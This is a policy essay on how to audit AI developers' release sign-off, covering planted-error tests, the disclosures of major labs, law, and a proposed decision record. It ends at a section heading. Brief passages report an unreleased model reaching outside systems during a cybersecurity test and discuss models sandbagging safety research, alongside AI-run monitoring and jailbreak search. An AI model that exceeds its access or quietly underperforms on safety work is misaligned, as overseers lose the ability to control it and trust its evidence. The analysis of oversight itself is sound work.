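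The effort a test takes depends mostly on how hard it is to make a convincing flaw. Airports have automated this, so planting another image takes them very little effort. Evans and colleagues found it challenging to invent patient names, numbers and histories for 100 mammograms, though they thought a hospital could make this a routine part of its quality checks. Planting four flaws in the evidence for a new AI model might take an expert a few days, and the second decision would take more of the executives' time. That seems a modest amount of work for a decision with such large consequences. Testing every minor update may not be worthwhile, but the organizer could test a random sample of them instead.

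The hardest objection to answer is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had screeners rate a representative sample of planted images. The screeners thought 24 percent contained visible artifacts and 26 percent showed unrealistic scenarios. Planted flaws in a safety case could be just as artificial, especially if the organizer has only a few hours to write them. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend a large library of items representative of what screeners need to find.

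Real mistakes are the best source for such a library. Some of the planted cancers in the mammogram study came from scans that radiologists had read as normal, one or two years before another scan revealed the disease. An AI developer could likewise reuse faults that were discovered only after earlier models were released, changing the details so that reviewers don't recognize them. The library would still lack faults that nobody has discovered, which may be the hardest to see, so a catch rate from planted flaws is more likely to be too high than too low.

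The measured catch rate may also become less accurate over time. Average scores at the European airport rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or had just seen the same images too often. The airport replaced at least 10 percent of its images every year. A developer with a much smaller stock of planted flaws should probably show each one to the same reviewers only once.

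## What AI developers disclose about their deployment decisions

Only people inside an AI developer know most of the faults that could go into a library of planted errors, so outsiders have to judge deployment sign-off from what the developers publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all describe their procedures, but none appears to publish how many proposed releases its reviewers refused, delayed or changed, so outsiders can't calculate even an approval rate.

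### Who signs off

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's experts draft a Risk Report on the dangers of its public models and some internal ones, and colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report with this feedback and decide whether the assessment is adequate and which plans can go ahead. They then send everything to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when the case for proceeding depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

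OpenAI gives its Safety Advisory Group one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards before the group advises leadership. Peters reported in The Verge in 2024 that the board's safety committee would have the authority to delay launches. This arrangement may soon change. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. The company is also preparing a new version of the *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

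At Google DeepMind, a Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's (2026) annual update on responsible AI. For models with severe potential risks, Google DeepMind (2025) added a safety case, which a "corporate governance body" must approve before general release. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company had extended these reviews to large internal rollouts of models past certain thresholds. The current version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), from April, has a new section on governance. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section thin and criticizes the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

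| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | The experts who draft the Risk Report | Safety Advisory Group | The team that prepares the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | Launch Review forum; a corporate governance body for safety cases |
| Who can overrule them | Board and trust, when their approval is required | The board's safety committee can delay a launch | Unclear, with limited accountability to outsiders |
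| What evidence they receive | Risk Report, internal feedback and any outside feedback | Recommendations based on capability and safeguards reports | Safety case |
| What goes in writing | Risks, safeguards and reasons for accepting the remaining risk | Capability and safeguards reports | Argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |

A company's board can usually overrule its chief executive, whatever a safety policy says, but a board that learns of a decision after it has been made hasn't signed off on it.

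Anthropic's policy calls for the most detailed written record of the three, but that record mostly explains why the company went ahead. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the internal feedback, the original proposal or any changes that reviewers demanded. The public therefore sees something like a final FISA application without the read copy. Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but like federal inspections of ethics boards, the review covers procedure and not whether the decisions were right.

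### What would count as an unfit release

A catch rate can only be measured against a standard that some proposals fail, and Anthropic's standard has become harder to fail. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to meet those recommendations if other developers don't.

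Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace. It still promises to delay highly capable models when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched. Otherwise, its executives weigh risks against benefits.

That may be a sensible policy, but it leaves few releases that the executives would clearly be wrong to approve. Judge Carr's point about low legal standards applies here too, because Anthropic's executives could apply their policy faithfully and never refuse a release. OpenAI's existing framework is stricter as written. It rules out deploying a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risks, but OpenAI's leadership decides what is sufficient.

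### Releases that were restricted, delayed or paused

The clearest example of testing that changed a release is Anthropic's Mythos line of models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported in May that the company, which had earlier called Mythos too dangerous for the general public, had made enough progress on safeguards to plan a wide release of models with similar abilities. Anthropic released the next model to everyone as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A small number of trusted partners received a version without those safeguards, Claude Mythos 5. A researcher's blog, ai.rud.is (2026), traces the decision to pre-release tests that found a large jump in cyberattack ability.

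This change was material by any definition, because it altered both who could use the model and what they could do with it. But the published accounts attribute it to the test results and don't describe a disagreement between the release team and the executives. As with Claude Mythos Preview, outsiders can't tell whether the executives refused a general release or approved a restricted one.

OpenAI's record has a similar gap. In July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's open-weight model, which anyone could download, to allow more safety tests. He did not credit the Safety Advisory Group in his announcement, and OpenAI released the model the following month. In August 2026, eWeek reported, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behavior. An unreleased model had gained access to outside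 systems during an internal cybersecurity test, which seems to have prompted the pause. The pause affected training, not a release.

The broadest restriction came on November 30, 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei is one of the two people who sign off on releases, so the pause is good evidence that at least one of them is willing to hold models back at a high cost. It is weaker evidence about how he reviews a particular proposal, because a chief executive could stop all releases for a while and still approve an unfit one afterwards without reading the test results closely.

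A worse risk rating doesn't always stop a release. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from its previous rating of very low. The change reflected greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. A low risk may still be acceptable, so the release doesn't show that the executives ignored the evidence.

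Conditions on a release are also useful only if the company keeps to them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to a disclosure in Anthropic's August Risk Report that contractors had exchanged messages with the company's models for eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anyone counting conditional approvals would have recorded the filters as a safeguard the whole time. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, as its policy requires for noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described. The Risk Report is more useful than a list of approvals because it includes such lapses.

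### What never reaches a reviewer

Developers drop many models before anyone proposes a release. The August Risk Report described an unreleased "Model 2" that Anthropic's staff were using heavily for coding and other work. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it trains but doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

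*Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the document, notes that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have withheld Model 2 because it was specialized for internal work, or because it was too capable or dangerous. If danger was the reason, the prospect of review may have deterred anyone from proposing its release, as it seems to deter some applications to the FISA court. If Model 2 was only an experiment, counting its non-release as a refusal would make Anthropic look stricter than it was.

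A model can also do harm without a public release, for example if a company's staff give it access to sensitive code or use it to train its successor. Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report to cover an internal model if its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. This requirement always applies to models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers a review process before internal deployment, but Anthropic doesn't publish how many internal uses it has considered or turned down.

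When Anthropic starts using a qualifying model internally between two Risk Reports, the next report must describe how the company made that decision and discuss whether it still looks reasonable given what the company has learned since. This is a modest form of audit, which approval statistics don't provide. The company is reviewing its own decision, but publishing the explanation gives outsiders something to check.

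A single official approval can also cover several decisions, so counting approvals can miss some of them. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each one can cover several models. If approving a report counted as one decision, the executives would make only two to four a year and would take five to ten years to reach 20. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves relevant development and deployment decisions. Counting those would give a larger total, but Anthropic publishes no log of them.

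A company can also release a model without prior review. The New York Times reported in June 2024, citing former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in late 2022 without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model. It then acknowledged that it had run small tests of an early version in its Bing search engine, and that the board hadn't reviewed them beforehand, although it approved them later.

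This case would count as an approval in a tally of final outcomes. The board's approval rate could be 100 percent whether proposals waited for its decision or the products were already in use. Only the dates of approval and first use would show which came first.

### How long testers get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI staff and outside testers said they had only days to run safety tests on the company's newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester recalled that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

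Anthropic has also had trouble with deadlines. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the required three-month interval ended, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. The current policy doesn't set a minimum number of days for testing a model before release.

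The number of days spent testing has also become a poorer measure of thoroughness, because automated systems can run in a day what once took people weeks. Some work is still hard to speed up. A biology expert may need time to judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon, and executives need time to consider a surprising result. A published timeline would therefore be more useful if it separated the days spent running tests from the days spent interpreting the results.

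Outside review of Anthropic's decisions tends to come late. Executives approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board, and the company may send it to outside reviewers up to a week after the board gets it. It asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days. The report published on August 14 covered the period up to July 15. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed two of the report's sections and published its reviews 67 and 83 days after the report came out. Those reviews could influence later releases, but not the decisions that the report covered.

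### Evidence that AI systems produce

None of the three developers appears to publish what share of its safety evidence comes from AI systems. Their documents describe individual tasks given to AI systems, which now include attacking safeguards, grading transcripts and monitoring other models.

One of these descriptions, in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), compares an automated system with people. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. The method had to match or exceed the combined findings of the hundreds of people in the company's bug bounty program, who earn rewards for the jailbreaks they find. Anthropic built the system, compared it with bug bounties on its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026, and announced in October that it had met the goal.

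On that task, replacing people with AI may have improved the evidence that the executives receive. Evidence is not worse just because no person produced it. But the comparison covers only one kind of fault, and a jailbreak is fairly easy to verify because anyone can check whether the model gave the forbidden answer. A claim that a model has no hidden aims is much harder to verify.

In a separate risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered whether a model might corrupt the evidence through "diffuse sandbagging", quietly doing poor work across many safety research tasks. This might not show up in the summary an executive reads. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for problems. It also plans to test its auditing methods by having people try to defeat them, which is similar to planting errors. That would measure how often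 the auditors catch problems, but not how often the executives who rely on the auditors do.

Anthropic's executives could probably get the raw test results if they asked. The company's policy entitles them to the Risk Report and the feedback on it. It neither grants nor denies them access to the underlying transcripts, but a chief executive would hardly need explicit permission to read those. Nobody can read tens of thousands of transcripts before a decision, so access matters mainly for spot checks, and Anthropic doesn't disclose whether its executives make any. OpenAI's leadership is a step further from the evidence, because it receives advice from a group that has read reports about the tests.

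At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, and they may well notice a missing result that the executives would overlook. Staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company must investigate and document each report. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports, but the public doesn't get a count.

### Dissent and outside reviewers

Disagreement is evidence that somebody assessed the case independently, but the published documents contain little disagreement from inside the companies. The August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment but has no section for employees' opinions.

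In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thinks the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR disagrees with Anthropic about whether the warning should have been triggered, not about whether Anthropic should have withdrawn a model.

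Outside reviewers' access to Anthropic has expanded quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but made no redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The team has six people, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

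That right mattered within weeks. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid giving other developers information that would speed up their work. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgment much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

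### What the law requires

GovAI describes the developers' own frameworks as a foundation for the main disclosure laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its main duties fall on companies that train the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework that describes how the company reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. A company can be fined for false or misleading statements about catastrophic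 risk. The law doesn't require a company to tell anyone when it decides internally against releasing a model.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that made it similar to the Californian law. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for the most information about the decision itself. The code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Before releasing a model that could pose systemic risks, a developer that has signed the safety chapter sends the EU's AI Office a report. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, when they would stop being acceptable, how the company decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced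 the decision. The code also suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, much longer than the few days OpenAI's testers described in 2025.

OpenAI's second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has sections on accepting risks, reporting on models and allocating responsibility. But the full reports go to the AI Office, and the public may see only summaries. Neither the two state laws nor the code requires a developer to count the proposals it turned down. Developers also report to the AI Office on models they have decided to release, so there would normally be no report on a model they decided against releasing.

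### Amodei's proposals and the objections

In November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation that would go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The government would be able to block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait would also give testers and evaluators time to finish before the company relied on the model.

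*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights an admission in Amodei's earlier essay that partly supports the case for embedded evaluators. Anthropic's safety documents run to hundreds of pages, Amodei wrote, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The FISA court's judges missed carefully hidden omissions for the same reason, because the party seeking approval chose what to disclose. An evaluator who can search the company's systems and talk to its staff might find a result that the Risk Report left out, and could also learn about proposals that teams dropped or changed before the formal decision.

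*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and can keep any authority it has over Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have government backing.

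Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its disagreement with Anthropic about the early warning threshold. That disagreement is some evidence of METR's independence, though it concerned a judgment that didn't stop any release. Legislation could answer the objection about authority by making access compulsory, but it wouldn't by itself supply enough qualified people. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

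Others object to Amodei's role. In response to the September essay, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

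Amodei partly agrees with Karpf. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the November essay warns against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. Stanton thinks legislation could advance after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, although the White House may resist it. Until then, the evaluators inside Anthropic work there at the company's invitation.

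## What a sign-off record should contain and how to read it

Embedded evaluators and regulators could judge deployment sign-off much more easily if developers kept a full record of each decision. A developer could open a file when a team first proposes to release a model or give one a new role inside the company, and keep adding to it after the release. The files would include the withdrawals, changes, reading times and test results that an approval rate leaves out.

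### What goes in the file

| Field | What the developer records | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| First version | Every proposal as the team first submitted it, including any it later withdrew | What did the reviewers have to judge? |
| Outcome | Approved as submitted (wording aside), approved with material changes, approved in part, refused, withdrawn after a signal, or withdrawn for another reason | What happened to everything that came in? |
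| Differences | A comparison of the first and final versions | Did anything change besides the wording? |
| Source of each change | Who first raised it, and when | Would it have happened without the review? |
| Reasons and dissent | Each reviewer's reasons, and objections in the objector's own words | Did anyone assess the case independently? |
| Evidence opened | The documents and logs each reviewer opened, not merely those the team supplied | Could the reviewer have seen the fault? |
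| Time | The time available before the deadline and the time spent on the file | Was a proper reading possible? |
| Provisional verdict | The reviewer's judgment before seeing the recommendation | Does the reviewer add anything to the advice? |
| Conditions | Each condition, its deadline and whether the developer met it | Did the safeguards exist in practice? |
| Later faults | Problems that came to light after release, and any sign of them in the file | What did the reviewers miss? |
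| Planted errors | The flawed and sound items in each test, and the reviewers' responses | What share of unfit proposals do they stop? |

The developer has to open the file as soon as anyone with a say in the decision comments on the proposal, even in a chat message. Otherwise a discouraging reply could end a proposal before anyone counted it, which is how some abandoned applications still fall outside the FISA court's reporting categories. The developer should also keep the files of failed proposals. Utah deletes denied affidavits, so nobody can check whether the judges were right to deny them.

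A sign-off record should separate proposals withdrawn after the reviewer found problems from those withdrawn for other reasons. Health Canada, the Canadian drug regulator, considered 272 new active substances between December 2015 and the end of 2022 and approved 257. According to *New drug submissions in Canada*, it formally refused two submissions and companies withdrew 14. In 11 of the withdrawals, the regulator had already identified problems with the data that would have prevented approval, so it stopped 13 submissions in total. One other withdrawal followed a disagreement between the company and the regulator about how to interpret heart data, and the company's reasons for another were unclear.

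The provisional verdict helps distinguish an executive who was persuaded by a recommendation to approve from one who approved without thinking about it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests periodically testing how people decide without the automated system's help. It also suggests that more than one person review high-stakes decisions independently, and that organizations document how often the reviewers agree. Anthropic already has two people sign off on its Risk Reports, so it could ask each for a written verdict before they talk to each other.

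### Which changes are material

Two people who read the same pair of documents should agree on which changes are material. A workable rule is that a change must do at least one of these things:

- alter who may use the model, what they may do with it, or when and where;
- add, remove or adjust a safeguard that someone has to operate;
- add, remove or correct evidence that supports the case for release, or change the conclusion drawn from it.

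A material change must also result from the review, so the coder needs to find a reviewer's question or comment dated before the change. Correcting the success rate of attacks on a safeguard from 0.3 to 3 percent counts as material, although it alters only a couple of characters. A new promise of "enhanced monitoring" is only a wording change if it doesn't name a system that somebody has to run.

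Two coders should apply the rule separately. The share of changes on which they agree can be misleading when most changes are trivial. If each coder picked five changes out of 100 at random and called them material, they would still agree on about 90 of the 100. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of changes on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders review 100 changes. They agree that 30 are material and 60 are not, and disagree on the other ten, with each coder calling five of those material. Then *p*ₒ is 0.90. Each coder has called 35 changes material, so *p*ₑ is 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545, and kappa is 0.355 / 0.455 = 0.78. Coders who chose at random would score about zero. A developer could require 0.8, a common benchmark, and add examples to the rule until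 its coders reach it.

Somebody who doesn't answer to the release team or the executives should then check the coding against the original documents. EDPS gives 10 percent as an example of a sampling rate and asks for samples that include different kinds of outcomes. That rate suits a system that makes thousands of decisions, but for a developer with 20 proposals it means checking two. If the files misdescribe three of the 20, a check of two has a 28 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a check of ten has an 89 percent chance. With so few proposals, the checker might as well read them all.

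A sample of the files won't include proposals that never got one, so the checker should also take a list of the models that customers or staff are using and look for the recorded decision on each.

### What drug companies left out

The record should quote the reviewers' objections because applicants tend to give incomplete accounts of them. The best evidence comes from the FDA. When it can't approve a drug application in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter that lists the deficiencies and may explain what further data would help. About 37 percent of drugs and biological products in the 2018–2022 review cycle received one (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*).

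For years, the public learned about most of the FDA's complete response letters from the companies, if at all. Managed Healthcare Executive (2015) described an FDA study comparing 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013 with the companies' press releases. Companies issued no press release for 18 percent of the letters. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Publishes Hundreds of Complete Response Letters* (2025) reports that the companies' announcements matched only 93 of the 687 statements in the letters, or 14 percent, and mentioned one of seven findings about deaths. Companies also omitted the FDA's demands for new trials 40 percent of the time, according to the HMP Global Learning Network.

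The FDA can also refuse to begin a full review of an application. In *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) found that companies disclosed 16 of 103 such refusals and 35 of the 644 reasons the FDA gave for them. Most of the reasons were scientific deficiencies, so the undisclosed ones weren't just about missing paperwork.

FDA staff carried out both studies, and the agency later used the 2015 results to argue for publishing its letters. A press release is shorter than a regulator's letter, and some of the omitted statements were presumably minor, but it is hard to think of a good reason to leave out a finding about deaths. An AI developer that describes its own release decisions has a similar incentive to omit its reviewers' strongest objections.

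In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters, but only for products it later approved. Most were already public in the approval files. In September, it added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. It named the companies but removed trade secrets, confidential commercial information and private personal details. Investors and patients could then compare what a company announced with what the FDA had told it. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) warned companies that incomplete statements might lead to lawsuits.

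The policy hasn't been stable. Fierce Biotech (2026) reported that the FDA suspended publication in April 2026 after an unnamed drug company petitioned against it, then released 14 more letters in July. The FDA also proposed a rule to give the policy a firmer legal basis and asked Congress for explicit authority. In November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that publication seemed to be on hold again. The FISA court's administrators, who are legally required to publish their counts, have done so every year since 2015. A developer that publishes its record voluntarily could stop in the year its record looks worst.

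### Whether regulators ask how often reviewers disagree

European data protection law restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and rest solely on automated processing. Companies can avoid some obligations by having real human review, so the law has had to define it. AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish regulator, quotes EU guidelines under which a company can't escape the restriction "by fabricating human involvement". An employee who routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it doesn't count as human involvement. In August 2026, CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) announced that the Dutch authority, working with its French counterpart, had fined Uber nearly €825 million for making automated decisions about drivers.

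In Britain, the test in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* is whether a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it, or applies the system's result without considering whether it is appropriate. This is a little weaker than the counterfactual test for a substantive sign-off, because a competent manager with full authority might think about every case and still miss most of the unfit ones.

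Regulators advise organizations to monitor disagreement. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, describes tracking how often a reviewer rejects the algorithm's result as a simple method, and treats the figure as a starting point for further investigation. The authority issued its final guidelines in July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). The EDPS lists the frequency of overrides and the error detection rate as possible performance indicators, and the ICO expects organizations to log each override and the reasons for it.

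The EDPS and the ICO don't set a target for overrides, and they would have trouble choosing one. The EDPS treats a system that needs frequent correction as unfit to use, and the ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), says that regular reversals on appeal may point to a fault in the system. An override rate is therefore as ambiguous as an approval rate, so regulators also suggest planting errors. The Dutch draft recommends repeated tests with misleading data, and the EDPS suggests regularly inserting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly people respond.

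Averages can also hide approvals given without real review. The ICO found that most employers who used automated recruitment tools believed their managers were making the decisions. In one case study, the tool rated candidates red, amber or green. The manager looked closely at the green candidates but only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concluded that the rejections were solely automated, even though a person had clicked the button. An AI developer's executives could similarly study every flagship release but sign minor updates unread, so for each kind of decision, a developer should report separately how long reviewers spent reading and what evidence they opened.

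### Two invented developers

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have each approved 20 of 20 final proposals. Their approval rates alone would give no reason to trust one over the other.

Alder's teams submitted 25 first versions. Reviewers approved ten as submitted, eight after material changes and two in part. Teams withdrew four after a discouraging signal and one because the company had canceled the product. Birch's teams submitted 20 first versions, and reviewers approved all of them, 19 without a material change.

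The percentages in brackets are 95 percent ranges. The counts are complete, so the ranges are needed only to estimate how the same people would treat similar proposals in future.

| Measure | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Final proposals approved | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Approved proposals edited in any way during review | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| First versions approved without material change | 10 of 25: 40% (21–61%) | 19 of 20: 95% (75–100%) |
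| First versions withdrawn after a signal | 4 of 25: 16% (5–36%) | 0 of 20: 0% (0–17%) |
| Median time the file was open | 2.5 hours | 6 hours |
| Decisions where an executive opened the raw results behind the main safety claim | 17 of 20: 85% (62–97%) | 4 of 20: 20% (6–44%) |
| Provisional verdict differed from the recommendation | 5 of 20: 25% (9–49%) | 0 of 20: 0% (0–17%) |
| Conditions met on time | 11 of 12: 92% (62–100%) | 2 of 2: 100% (16–100%) |
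| Planted flaws caught | 16 of 20: 80% (56–94%) | 3 of 20: 15% (3–38%) |
| Sound items wrongly challenged | 2 of 20: 10% (1–32%) | 1 of 20: 5% (0–25%) |
| Releases with a serious fault discovered later | 2 of 20: 10% (1–32%) | 1 of 20: 5% (0–25%) |

Of the 16 proposals Birch edited, 15 had changes only to the wording, and in 16 of its 20 decisions no executive opened the raw results. The file may have been open on an unattended screen for most of the six hours recorded. Birch would still look like the stricter developer if it published only the number of proposals it edited and the hours its executives had the files open.

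Alder's reviewers made far more material changes, which is good evidence that they affect what the company releases but weak evidence that they are better at finding faults, since Alder's teams may just submit rougher first versions. The provisional verdicts are also weak evidence. Birch's executives never disagreed with the recommendation, but they may seldom have had reason to if their advisers are excellent.

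The planted flaws provide the best comparison. Alder's executives caught 80 percent of the flaws and wrongly challenged 10 percent of the sound items, so they can clearly tell flawed items from sound ones. Birch's executives challenged three flawed items and one sound one, a difference small enough to be chance. The uncertainty ranges for Alder's and Birch's catch rates don't overlap, though they would be wider if the flaws weren't independent tests.

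About three of Alder's 20 releases may have gone out with a fault that should have stopped them. Leaving out the canceled product, Alder's reviewers stopped or changed 14 of 24 first versions, or 58 percent. The earlier formula for the base rate then gives (0.58 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 69 percent, so around 17 first versions were unfit. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of unfit proposals would have missed about three of them. If the true catch rate is 94 percent, the estimate drops to about one. Both estimates assume that the planted flaws were about as hard to spot as real ones.

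The same formula doesn't give a useful estimate for Birch. A false rejection rate of 5 percent implies that none of Birch's proposals were unfit, while a rate of 2 percent, which also fits the test result, implies that nearly a quarter were unfit and that reviewers approved about four of those. Birch's record therefore suggests that its sign-off would stop few flaws of the planted kinds, but it doesn't show that Birch has released anything dangerous.

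The faults discovered later don't help much either. Alder had one more than Birch, but that could easily be chance, or Alder may have looked harder for faults. Birch's perfect score on conditions is based on only two.

### How to game the record

A developer that wanted to look careful could improve any one of these measures without improving its review, but most ways of doing so leave signs elsewhere in the record.

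| Measure | How to game it | What would expose this |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Submit proposals that nobody means to carry out | No staff, budget or launch date behind them, and no better catch rate on planted flaws |
| Material changes | Leave safeguards out of the first version so that reviewers can ask for them | The team's earlier working drafts |
| Edited proposals | Ask for many trivial edits | Independent coding of which changes are material |
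| Withdrawals after a signal | Relabel projects that the company canceled for business reasons | The date and text of the supposed signal |
| Time spent | Leave the file open | The evidence opened and the questions asked |
| Evidence opened | Click on every document | Planted flaws that only a reader of the raw results could find |
| Provisional disagreement | Write a token objection and drop it | Whether the written reasons identify a fault that the team then had to fix |
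| Conditions met | Impose conditions that the team already meets | The safeguards in the first version |
| Few later faults | Avoid looking for them | Outside tests and reports from users |
| Planted-error results | Leak the flaws to the reviewers | Results on new flaws that outsiders wrote |

Deliberately weak first drafts are probably the hardest tactic to detect, because no one has to lie. A team that knows its reviewers like to ask for a usage limit might leave it out and add it on request. Both sides would look good, and the coding rule would count the change as material. The team's earlier drafts would usually reveal this. If the limit appears in an early draft, is missing from the submitted version and returns at a reviewer's request, the request added nothing to what the team had already written.

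Leaked tests are easier to spot. If reviewers catch 19 of 20 reused flaws but only 8 of 20 new ones of similar difficulty, they have probably learned about the old ones. The organizer should then throw out the reused flaws and report only the result on the new ones.

A determined developer could fake several fields at once, but it would have to keep the drafts, messages, reading logs and test results consistent with one another. This would require more employees than faking one field, and any of them could report it.

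### Who should see it

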